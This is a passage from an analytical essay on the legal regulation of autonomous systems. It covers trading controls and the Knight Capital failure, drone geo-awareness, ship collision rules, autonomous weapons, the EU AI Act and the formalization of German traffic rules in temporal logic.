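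ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader and can be overridden. A hard block is regimentation, since the algorithm cannot send the forbidden order. Firms must have hard blocks, while soft blocks are only strongly recommended. The regulation still lets a firm submit a hard-blocked order in exceptional circumstances, for one specific trade, once the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

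Limits of this kind don't detect market manipulation. A trader might place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept, to make demand look stronger than it is, and every order could be within its limits. Recognising the scheme requires looking at the pattern of orders and judging their purpose. The EU regulation leaves this to enforcement, through an automated surveillance system that must flag suspicious activity by the following trading day. Staff then investigate, and the firm reports to the authority where appropriate. A faster check for disorderly trading raises alerts within five seconds, and the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

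A firm engaged in high-frequency trading must keep much fuller records than EU law requires of a driverless car. It must record every order immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years. The format allows for times to the microsecond and a code identifying the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Firms must also record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it.

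### Knight Capital's missing checks

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault on one of the eight servers that routed its orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how several controls failed to stop the fault. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

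Knight's router split parent orders into child orders. A function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still installed. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, or software switch, that had activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to the eighth server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

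When the market opened, orders carrying the flag started Power Peg on that server. Because it had no working counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the customers' parent orders were complete. It generated millions of child orders from 212 parent orders, and within about 45 minutes Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

One of Knight's controls capped an order's price at 9.5% from the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that Knight received before the opening, as these were. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The limit was a norm with neither regimentation nor working enforcement. Knight ended the episode holding about $3.5 billion of stock in some companies and owing $3.15 billion in others. Its main monitoring tool relied on people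 watching a screen that did not display the limits. Before the opening, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the Power Peg error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Simply comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault, and the SEC listed the lack of such a comparison among Knight's failings. The running total that ESMA now expects firms to check serves the same purpose.

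Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The case was mainly about Knight's controls, its written procedures and its chief executive's defective annual certification. A broker without adequate controls breaches the rule even if its software never fails, so the SEC did not have to prove that each of the millions of orders was unlawful. The SEC also found that some of the trading broke the short-selling rules, which govern the sale of shares that the seller does not own.

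### Drones that warn the pilot

EU drone law gives separate duties to states, operators, pilots and manufacturers. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, a member state may define geographical zones for safety, security, privacy or environmental reasons. It can ban drones from a zone or allow them only under conditions such as prior authorisation. It must publish the zones in a common digital format. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the flight, must load current zone data into the drone if the drone has a system for it. The remote pilot must check the zones before take-off and comply with their limits during the flight.

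Most drones sold for ordinary use have a class label, and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945 requires manufacturers to equip those in classes C1, C2 and C3 with a geo-awareness system. This system compares the drone's position with the zone data and alerts the pilot when it detects a potential breach. It must also alert the pilot when the position signal is too poor for the system to work properly.

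A C2 drone's geo-awareness system must warn the pilot before the drone enters a restricted zone, but it does not have to stop the drone. Suppose a state bans drones within 500 metres of a hospital's helicopter pad, and a C2 drone is 550 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second. The system has five seconds to warn the pilot before the drone enters the zone. If the pilot flies into the zone despite the warning, the pilot has broken the rule, but the manufacturer has complied with its duty. Manufacturers may add a function that keeps the drone out of a zone. The regulation then requires that function to work without endangering the flight and to inform the pilot clearly when it holds the drone back.

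There are good reasons to prefer a warning to an automatic block. The hospital may have permission to inspect its own roof with a drone, and a block based only on the map would prevent that lawful flight. Zone data can be out of date, and a drone that stops or turns by itself because of a position error could create a new danger. But a warning does not stop a pilot who intends to enter the zone.

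The same regulation does use regimentation for simpler limits. A C1 drone, for instance, must be unable to exceed 19 metres per second in level flight. It must also have a height limit of 120 metres, although the manufacturer may let the pilot select a different value. Class C6 drones, which can fly out of the pilot's sight under one of the EU's standard scenarios, must have a way to stop them leaving a volume of airspace that the operator has programmed. An engineer can build in a speed limit without knowing where the drone will fly or who has given permission, whereas zone restrictions depend on both.

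Many drones also have to broadcast an identification signal during flight, with the operator's registration number and the drone's position, height, course and speed. A police officer with a receiver could use this signal to detect a breach, but operators in the ordinary "open" category have no general duty to store a log of each flight. Operators in the "specific" category, which covers riskier flights, must keep information about their operations for at least three years.

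### Collision rules and good seamanship

The international collision regulations of 1972 (COLREGs) govern how ships avoid collisions at sea. Many of the rules impose duties on a "vessel", so their wording covers a ship without a crew. However, a ship cannot answer for a collision in court, and Rule 2 also refers to the owner, master and crew.

Parts of the COLREGs are easy to translate into code. Risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change. When two powered ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way, and should avoid passing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. A ship counts as overtaking another if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from the other ship's side.

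Say an autonomous cargo ship detects a tanker crossing from 40 degrees off its starboard bow. Over six minutes, the tanker's compass bearing stays at 070 while the distance falls from 6 to 4 nautical miles. The ships are closing at 20 knots and would collide in about 12 minutes. A program can work this out from radar readings and conclude that the cargo ship must give way.

The next step is less exact, because Rule 8 requires action in "ample time" and with due regard to good seamanship but gives no figures in minutes or miles. A developer might program the ship to turn at least ten minutes before a predicted collision and to pass no closer than one mile. These limits would be sensible in open water, but in a crowded strait a one-mile gap may be impossible, and a turn to avoid the tanker could put the ship in the path of a ferry. The rules for crossing and overtaking mostly deal with two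 ships at a time, so a ship may have to hold its course for one vessel while giving way to another.

Rule 2 of the COLREGs makes any fixed set of limits incomplete. Following the other rules does not excuse neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen, or the special circumstances of the case, may require, and immediate danger may make it necessary to depart from those rules. A court can therefore find fault with a ship that met every limit in its software, and it will consider what competent mariners do, which no treaty lists. The Dutch ban on causing danger on the road raises the same difficulty, but the COLREGs also refer to the practice of a profession, which has hardly begun to form for autonomous ships. It is also unclear how far cameras and microphones can satisfy the duty to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing".

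The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for these vessels in May 2026. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Code covers cargo ships subject to SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, as the US Coast Guard's blog, Maritime Commons, also reports in *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The Code is resolution MSC.595(111), annexed to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

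The Code is goal-based, meaning that it requires designers to make an autonomous ship as safe as a conventional one but leaves much of the method to them. It supplements existing law, so autonomous ships must also comply with SOLAS and the IMO's other mandatory instruments. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from an office on land. The Code applies to remotely operated and autonomous ships even if they have crew on board, according to *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the NUS Centre for International Law's analysis of an advanced draft.

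States will now gather experience with the voluntary code. The IMO plans to develop a mandatory code from 2028, expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and intends it to enter into force on 1 January 2032. In the meantime, existing law largely determines what an autonomous ship must record. SOLAS requires most large ships to carry a voyage data recorder, which stores the ship's position, speed, heading and radar picture, along with conversations on the bridge. If nobody is on the bridge, investigators would need a record of the software's decisions in place of those conversations.

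### Judgement in the law of armed conflict

The rules on attacks in war are mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality as customary law. Neither principle makes an exception for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

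The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A person's status can change within minutes. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and combatants gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If a person's status is in doubt, the attacker must treat them as a civilian.

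An image classifier might assign an 80% probability that a man is carrying a rifle. He could be a soldier, a farmer guarding animals or a fighter about to surrender, and the law treats them differently. The percentage measures only the classifier's confidence about the object, so raising the threshold to 99% would not resolve doubt about the man's legal status. The Protocol does not specify how much of that doubt is too much.

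The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Turning this rule into a formula would require a common unit for civilian deaths and military advantage, which the law does not provide. Armed forces use software to estimate civilian casualties, but such an estimate covers only one side of the comparison. The military advantage depends on the commander's plan and on what destroying the target would achieve at that moment. A weapon launched hours earlier may have no information about either.

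The Protocol places duties of precaution on people, namely "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon can make some of these judgements in advance by restricting where it operates, for how long and against what targets. This is easiest for a weapon such as a naval gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles far from civilian traffic. It is harder in a town, where the facts behind the commander's judgement can change after the launch.

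The United States also addresses the question through policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. "Appropriate" is open to interpretation too, but the directive at least leaves the assessment to people.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers examine the weapon and its expected uses, so they cannot certify that every later attack will be lawful. But they can restrict or reject a system whose target recognition is too unreliable for use near civilians.

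Software updates make this review harder because Article 36 does not specify when an altered weapon becomes a new one. In finance, ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining machine-learning components, and it warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material one. A state could apply the same practice to weapons, but Article 36 does not explicitly require it. The article also does not set a method of review or require states to publish the results, so outsiders often cannot tell how thoroughly a state examined a system.

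### Process duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across sectors but leaves most of the systems above to other laws. It excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes and leaves most requirements for vehicles, aviation and marine equipment to the laws for those sectors. AI-based trading is not currently on the Act's list of high-risk uses, as ESMA notes, though that list is subject to annual review.

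The main duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. The second is AI that serves as a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, when EU safety laws such as those for toys and lifts require an outside assessment of that product. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product group.

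Under the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, is the provider, and an employer who uses the software is the deployer. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the software's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the software against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, which it chooses itself, as companies do under the US market access rule.

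Article 12 requires the software to be able to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but for most systems the Act does not list the events to record. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include the time of each use and the input data that led to a match. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

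Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the software so that people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on automated output, because a recruiter who accepts every ranking in two seconds would defeat the purpose of oversight. It does not require a person to approve each ranking.

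After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the software's performance to evaluate whether it still complies. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the provider may have to report an unlawful result even if nobody suffered physical harm.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into something engineers can follow. The European standards bodies prepare them at the Commission's request. If the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method must itself show that the method is good enough. Delays in preparing the standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement. A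 standard can specify how to test recruitment software for bias and document the results, but it is much harder to write one that settles whether a particular rejection is lawful under each country's employment law.

If the software ranks a woman lower because her CV shows a gap for maternity leave, the employer may have broken equality law by relying on the ranking. Whether the provider has broken the AI Act depends on whether it looked for this kind of bias, tested for it, took suitable measures and gave the employer proper instructions. A careful provider could therefore comply even if its software produced this result once, but having no risk management system would be a breach even if every ranking were fair.

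Some of the Act's rules are closer to the system's own conduct. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, bans certain practices, and generally requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind those chatbots, have separate duties that again mostly concern documentation, evaluation and risk management. The Act does not require AI systems to obey the law in general, whereas the EU's vehicle regulation requires driverless cars to obey traffic law.

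In the table, "record" means what the law requires somebody to keep or transmit. Companies and armed forces may log far more.

| Regime | Who owes the duty? | What conduct is required? | When is it checked? | What record is required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles (EU approval) | Manufacturer | The vehicle obeys national traffic rules | Before approval, then through monitoring and reports | Listed occurrences, not every breach |
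| Trading (US Rule 15c3-5) | Broker or dealer with market access | Controls reject orders outside set limits | Before each order; review of the controls at least yearly | Description of the controls, procedures, reviews and certifications |
| Trading (EU Regulation 2017/589) | Investment firm | Orders stay within limits; the firm watches for disorder and manipulation | Before each order, in real time and by the next trading day | Software changes; for high-frequency trading, every order for five years |
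| Drones (EU) | Pilot and operator for the flight; manufacturer for the equipment | The pilot respects zones; the drone warns of a potential breach | Before sale, before take-off and during flight | Identification broadcast for many drones; operational records for riskier flights |
| Ships (COLREGs, SOLAS and the voluntary IMO code) | Owner, master and crew | The ship follows the collision rules and good seamanship | Certification and surveys; conduct usually after an incident | Voyage data recorder on most large ships |
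| Weapons (Additional Protocol I) | States, and those who plan or decide on attacks | Attacks respect distinction and proportionality; states review new weapons | Before adoption, then before and during each attack | Article 36 prescribes none |
| High-risk AI (EU AI Act) | Mainly the provider, with some duties on the deployer | Risk management, logging, human oversight and monitoring | Before sale and throughout the system's life | Technical documentation, and logs for at least six months |

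## Why a legal requirement may call for machine-checkable rules

The EU requires driverless vehicles to obey national traffic rules. It may seem to follow that engineers should build vehicles that reason about those rules, but the argument takes six steps:

1. The law makes lawful conduct by the system a condition of using it.
2. No human judges each of the system's acts as it happens.
3. The maker must therefore show that the system complies, both before and during use.
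4. The system meets so many situations that only automated checking can show this.
5. Automated checking needs norms with determinate conditions, which a program can find to be met or unmet from recorded facts.
6. The agent itself should reason with those norms.

Where the first five hold, they make a good case for machine-checkable norms. The last, a claim about how the agent works internally, does not follow from them.

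### Conduct, supervision and proof

Driverless vehicles in the EU must behave lawfully as a condition of use, but many other legal duties concern process, such as a recruitment software provider's duty to manage risk or a broker's duty to maintain controls. The argument for machine-checkable rules mostly fails for these duties, because an auditor can check a company's procedures without a formal version of employment or securities law. The argument does apply where the process includes testing against thresholds, because someone then has to define what counts as a failure.

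The claim that no human judges each act is better supported. Prakken points out that legal software has traditionally helped people classify past conduct, whereas an autonomous system has to determine the legal status of what it is about to do, often without anyone able to check or override it. Germany's technical supervisor is a partial exception, judging only the manoeuvres that the vehicle submits.

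A manufacturer can also show compliance without passing a fixed test, since regulators may accept a safety case, as the UN instruments on automated driving do. The manufacturer might argue that its cars rarely speed because its maps are good and its planner is well designed. A competent reviewer would ask how rarely, and the manufacturer would have to count breaches over some distance to answer.

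### How much driving shows that breaches are rare

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that its vehicles break a rule less than once per 10,000 km. Let p be the probability of a breach in any one kilometre. If the kilometres are independent of one another, the probability of driving n kilometres without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The manufacturer needs n to be so large that a vehicle with one breach per 10,000 km would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

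e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

With p = 1/10,000, n is about 30,000 km. If the vehicle covers that distance without a breach, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one breach per 10,000 km. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The calculation assumes that the checker detects every breach. If it misses a fifth of them, it records on average only 0.8 breaches per 10,000 km for a vehicle that actually commits one, and the distance the vehicle must drive without a recorded breach rises to 3/(0.8 × 1/10,000), or 37,500 km.

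Both figures also assume that breaches are independent of each other and that the test driving is representative of later use. Motorway driving in dry weather is poor evidence of how a vehicle will behave at city junctions in the rain. The 37,500 km figure also assumes that the checker misses breaches at random. If the checker and the vehicle rely on the same outdated map, which lacks a new speed limit, the checker will miss every breach that results, and more test driving will not reveal them.

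A manufacturer could also discard each failed run and start again. A vehicle that averages exactly one rule violation per 10,000 km has a 5% chance of driving 30,000 km without one, but over 20 attempts it has a 64% chance of at least one clean run. An authority therefore needs to see the failed runs too.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same method to deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. The same fleet would cover 30,000 km in seven and a half hours. Road testing is therefore a practical way to measure fairly common traffic breaches, but not deaths. However, a breach at an empty junction is easier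 to overlook than a death, so somebody has to search for it.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, a safety researcher defends such calculations as a check on overoptimism. They show whether the evidence would support a claim even in the best case, where nothing relevant changed during the test. For a realistic assessment, the researcher prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence already justified by the manufacturer's precautions. This approach fits a safety case well because it treats the incident-free kilometres as one piece of evidence alongside the design documents and simulations.

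People could do some of this checking. At 25 mph, 30,000 km is about 750 hours of driving, which one reviewer could watch in about 94 eight-hour days. A random sample of that size would be enough to estimate the rate of breaches in a large fleet. But the manufacturer may have to repeat the review after every significant software change, and sampling does not catch every breach. If 1,500 vehicles each drive five hours a day, watching all of it would take more than 900 full-time reviewers. Someone watching a recording also cannot stop a breach before it happens. Automated checking is therefore needed most where the law requires strict compliance, and less where it requires only an acceptable rate of breaches.

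### Open texture, rules and standards

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why legal words are hard to define exactly. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, which share only some of a car's features. Whoever applies the rule has to decide whether the new case is similar enough in the respects that matter. Guidelines on interpretation reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they too use general words.

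Hart thought the vagueness of language was only part of the explanation. Lawmakers also cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. The authority that banned vehicles put quiet ahead of the use of cars, but it had not decided whether quiet should also come before children's use of toy cars. A programmer could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, and the program could then classify the toy car even though nobody had weighed the children's pleasure against the noise. A checking program can thus return a definite verdict on a question that the law has left open.

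*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts a disagreement between Hart and his critic Lon Fuller over a rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones, while Fuller argued that a rule's language alone never determines the outcome. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the ban was meant for it. Such cases are harder for automated checking than those in Hart's penumbra, because a designer can list the words that look vague and send those cases to a person, but the program would report the memorial as a clear breach.

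Legislators can set the content of a legal requirement before people act, or leave a court to supply it afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first kind of requirement a rule and the second a standard. A 50 km/h limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, as is Britain's benchmark of the "careful and competent" driver. Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. A vehicle applies traffic law continuously, so the one-off expense of writing a rule is likely to be worthwhile.

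Hart thought that rules work best where few circumstances would change our view of an act, or where people mainly need a common convention, such as which side of the road to use. Much of traffic law is like this. Prakken found that the detailed Dutch traffic regulations are generally concrete, because road users have to coordinate quickly, but that some of their terms are vague. For example, drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible", and they may use a motorway's hard shoulder only in an emergency.

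Even a condition that is clear to people can be indeterminate for a machine. Dutch road users must not cut across a motorised funeral procession. Most people would recognise one, but an automated vehicle has to use camera images to distinguish it from an ordinary queue of dark cars.

### Thresholds from courts, regulators and driving data

The usual reply to the problem of open texture is that courts and regulators make vague standards specific. Hart described two ways to do this. A legislature can require "safe systems" of work and delegate the details to an administrative body, which issues them before it punishes anyone. The legislature can also leave a standard such as due care to the courts, whose precedents gradually fill it in, although some people will learn what the standard required only after breaching it. The EU's formula for collisions with vehicles that cut in is an example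 of delegation, because it gives manufacturers a number in advance.

Engineers have begun to use both kinds of source. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys the methods. To formalise the German duty to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front, one group of researchers worked with legal experts and drew on court decisions and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. A second group analysed hundreds of lane changes by human drivers to find how far a car typically moves sideways before it interferes with others. A third allowed speeds up to 5% above the limit to match how the police enforce it.

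These thresholds do not have equal legal weight. A court's interpretation of "sufficient" is evidence of what the law requires, but data about drivers shows only what they do, which may be unlawful. The tolerance is even weaker evidence, because a car doing 52 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is breaking the limit even if nobody would fine the driver.

Prakken argues that engineers need a policy that makes the vehicle comply with a vague term, not a full specification of the term's meaning. He suggests that industry and government develop standards for this together. Suppose the courts would accept any gap above 50 metres in given conditions, but have not decided about smaller ones. A vehicle that always keeps more than 50 metres in those conditions complies, however the courts rule on smaller gaps. A log showing 45 metres does not prove a breach, so a person would have to review it.

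This one-sided check may make a vehicle so cautious that it impedes traffic, which is also unlawful. In dense traffic, a car that merges only when the gap is certain to be sufficient may never merge, so an engineer who allows a generous margin for one vague duty may cause a breach of another. Where the margins overlap, somebody has to decide how much delay a given danger justifies, as Hart would have expected.

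Automated checking needs determinate conditions, but these can be cautious substitutes for the legal ones. (Language models that read statutes might make substitutes unnecessary, if people could trust their interpretations.) Many of these conditions have yet to be written. Manas and colleagues report that most research has dealt with a subset of traffic rules, such as those for motorways or basic traffic signals. They call it "daunting" to encode even one jurisdiction's full traffic code and keep it up to date.

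### Regulation by design and the rigidity of code

Legal scholars call building norms into machines "regulation by design". Leenes and Lucivero (2015), in *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, distinguish regulation imposed on robots, by robots and in robots. They argue that because robots act with some independence, designers and regulators have to ask how to make robots' behaviour comply with legal norms, and that regulation by design is one way to do this. Their main example is automated cars.

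Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017), in *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, add that the law can regulate a robot only through the people who design, build or work with it, because a robot has no legal capacity to act. They also see a tension between the effectiveness and the legitimacy of regulating through technology. Software can apply a norm every time, but it applies the designer's interpretation of that norm, and the designer is usually a private company.

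Some scholars doubt that a built-in norm is still law. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity* endorses Roger Brownsword's argument that a law nobody can disobey is discipline, management or administration rather than law. It adds that the same is true of a norm nobody can contest in court. The first objection matters less for driverless cars than for people, since a car loses no freedom when its software prevents speeding. The second is more serious, because a court can review the car's interpretation of a word such as "emergency" only after the journey.

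Code also preserves its programmers' understanding of the law at the time they wrote it. Hildebrandt calls legal norms or policies expressed in computer code "code-driven law", and the subtitle of her *Code-driven Law*, "Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past", describes this worry. If a court rules that drivers must leave 60 metres where lawyers had thought 50 was enough, human drivers can adjust as soon as they learn of the ruling. Every vehicle in a fleet programmed with the old figure will keep leaving 50 metres until an engineer changes it. Storing legal thresholds separately from the rest of the program, as in a normative agent, makes them easier to inspect and update.

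Norms that developers leave unwritten are still rigid. Developers commonly test vehicles against "play books" of scenarios, which contain assumptions about what traffic law requires. Prakken reports that Leenes and Lucivero warned that these assumptions may be incomplete or oversimplified, and that errors are hard to find because nobody has made the assumptions explicit. An explicit norm can be just as wrong, but a lawyer can read it and point out the error.

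### Whether the agent itself must reason with norms

An external checker could meet every need that the argument has identified so far. Before release, engineers can compare the vehicle's behaviour with a formal model of traffic law that the vehicle never uses. On the road, a separate monitor can check the vehicle's conduct. Manas and colleagues describe one that continuously checks speeds and the distances between vehicles, and can trigger emergency braking when the vehicle crosses a threshold. In another project, researchers mathematically proved that their checking program was correct, to ensure that programming errors would not make it miss a breach. Evidence from such tools could satisfy a regulator even if the car's driving software is a trained network that contains no explicit traffic rules.

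So anyone who wants the agent itself to reason with norms needs further grounds, and one is that norms conflict. A monitor can reject every plan that breaks a rule, but if all the available plans break one, the vehicle still has to act. Researchers have proposed "rulebooks", which rank rules by priority so that a planner breaks a less important rule to satisfy a more important one, as when a vehicle may leave the centre of its lane to avoid a collision. An engineer can settle many such conflicts in advance, and Prakken suggests automatically translating the law's priorities into explicit exceptions that engineers can link to the design. This works for conflicts that somebody foresaw, but the less predictable the surroundings, the more useful it is for the agent to compare the norms itself.

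Exceptions raise a similar issue. Manas and colleagues describe a system with a base rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for carefully passing a stalled vehicle. A monitor with both rules can distinguish a justified crossing from an unjustified one. But to use the exception, the driving software has to check whether the vehicle ahead has stalled and whether there is room to pass, and something has to trigger that check. If the software treats the line as impassable, it will wait behind the stalled vehicle even if the monitor would classify the crossing as justified. A trained network might learn when to pass from examples, but its designers would need enough examples of each exception.

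A more practical reason is that traffic laws differ between countries. Turning right on a red light is lawful in most US states but not in some other countries. Engineers can give a normative agent the local norms and keep its planner, whereas a network trained on American driving may need retraining. One simple normative agent, a planner in the survey by Manas and colleagues, retrieves the rules that apply to the scene and removes the manoeuvres that would violate them, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone.

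The need to explain a choice also favours explicit norms, though how much depends on who is asking. If a court wants to know whether a car was allowed to cross a line, an external program can work that out from the log. But an investigator who wants to prevent it from happening again has to know why the car crossed. If a network chose the manoeuvre and another program later found that an exception for passing a stalled vehicle covered it, the investigator would know that the crossing was lawful but not what caused it. The car might cross the same line tomorrow when no exception applies. An agent that used the exception to make its choice can record this, and the investigator can then check whether it correctly recognised the stalled vehicle.

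## Writing duties and prohibitions in a formal language

An external checker and an agent that reasons with norms both need the norm in a form that a program can evaluate. For traffic law, researchers often use temporal logic, because many duties concern the order and timing of events. A driver has to signal before overtaking, for example, and stop before passing a stop sign. Much of this work deals with German law. Formalizing even its seemingly simple duty to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead takes several decisions that the legislature never made.

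### Always, eventually and within a time limit

A formula in temporal logic is true or false of a trace. "The speed is always at or below 50 km/h" is false of the earlier speed log, which contains a reading of 53. "The car eventually stops" is true if the car is stationary at some moment. While the journey continues, nobody can show that a car has broken a duty to stop eventually, because it may still stop. If the duty is to stop within ten seconds, a car that is still moving after ten seconds has certainly broken it.

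The usual symbols, with p and q for statements about a single moment, are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later moment ("always") |
| F p | p holds now or at some later moment ("eventually") |
| X p | p holds at the next moment |
| P p | p held at the previous moment |
| O p | p holds now or held at least once before |
| p U q | p holds until q does |

A time limit goes in square brackets, so O[0,3] p means that p held at some point in the last three seconds. The signs ∧, ∨ and ⇒ stand for "and", "or" and "if … then". The letters O, F and P are unrelated to the operators with the same letters in deontic logic.

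Linear temporal logic can express that signalling comes before overtaking, but not that it comes at least three seconds before. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so it can express both.

### From the German traffic code to a formula

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) divides the work of formalizing traffic rules into four steps, starting with collecting the legal sources. For safe distance, these are section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation and a matching provision of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic codes. In the English translation used in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), section 4(1) requires a driver "as a rule" to stay far enough behind another vehicle to "be able to pull up safely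 even if it suddenly slows down or stops", but it gives no figure in metres.

Next, the researchers use court decisions, legal commentaries and help from lawyers to restate the duty more exactly in ordinary language. In this version, the vehicle must keep enough distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or more of them stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the vehicle behind must restore it within a set time. This version is still in prose so that lawyers can check it. Maierhofer and colleagues explain the vague wording of traffic law differently from Hart. They argue that the wording is vague because courts often have to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an automated vehicle records the scene around it and can apply an exact rule.

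Court decisions change how some duties are formalised. German traffic law does not define overtaking, for example. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) took it to mean changing lane, passing a vehicle and returning to the original lane. But Esterle and colleagues found a 1968 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice under which passing is enough. The law also requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster than the one it overtakes. A court had set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other.

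The third step is to define predicates, which are yes-or-no questions that a program can answer from a map and the vehicles' positions and speeds. Another vehicle is "in front" if its rear bumper is further along the road than the automated vehicle's front bumper. It is "in the same lane" if the two vehicles share at least one lane, so a vehicle that straddles a line counts as in both lanes.

Finally, the researchers combine the predicates into a formula. Without the part about vehicles that cut in, it is

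G (sameLane ∧ inFront ⇒ safeDistance)

or, in words: at every moment, if another vehicle is in the same lane and in front, the gap to it is safe. Esterle and colleagues write all their rules in this form, with a premise for when the rule applies and a conclusion for what the vehicle must then do. They put exceptions into the premise.

### The safe distance in metres

The predicate safeDistance compares the actual gap with the smallest gap that would avoid a collision if the leading vehicle braked as hard as it could. Let v be speed, a braking deceleration and δ the following vehicle's reaction time, with f for the following vehicle and l for the leading one. The follower travels v_f·δ before it starts to brake and another v_f²/(2a_f) before it stops. The leader travels v_l²/(2a_l) while it brakes, and the follower can use that stretch of road as well. The required gap is therefore

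d = v_f·δ + v_f²/(2a_f) − v_l²/(2a_l)

If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and only the distance covered during the reaction time remains. The table gives the result for a follower at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| Leader's speed | Braking of follower and leader | Reaction time | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | equal | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| 30 m/s | equal | 1 s | 30 m |
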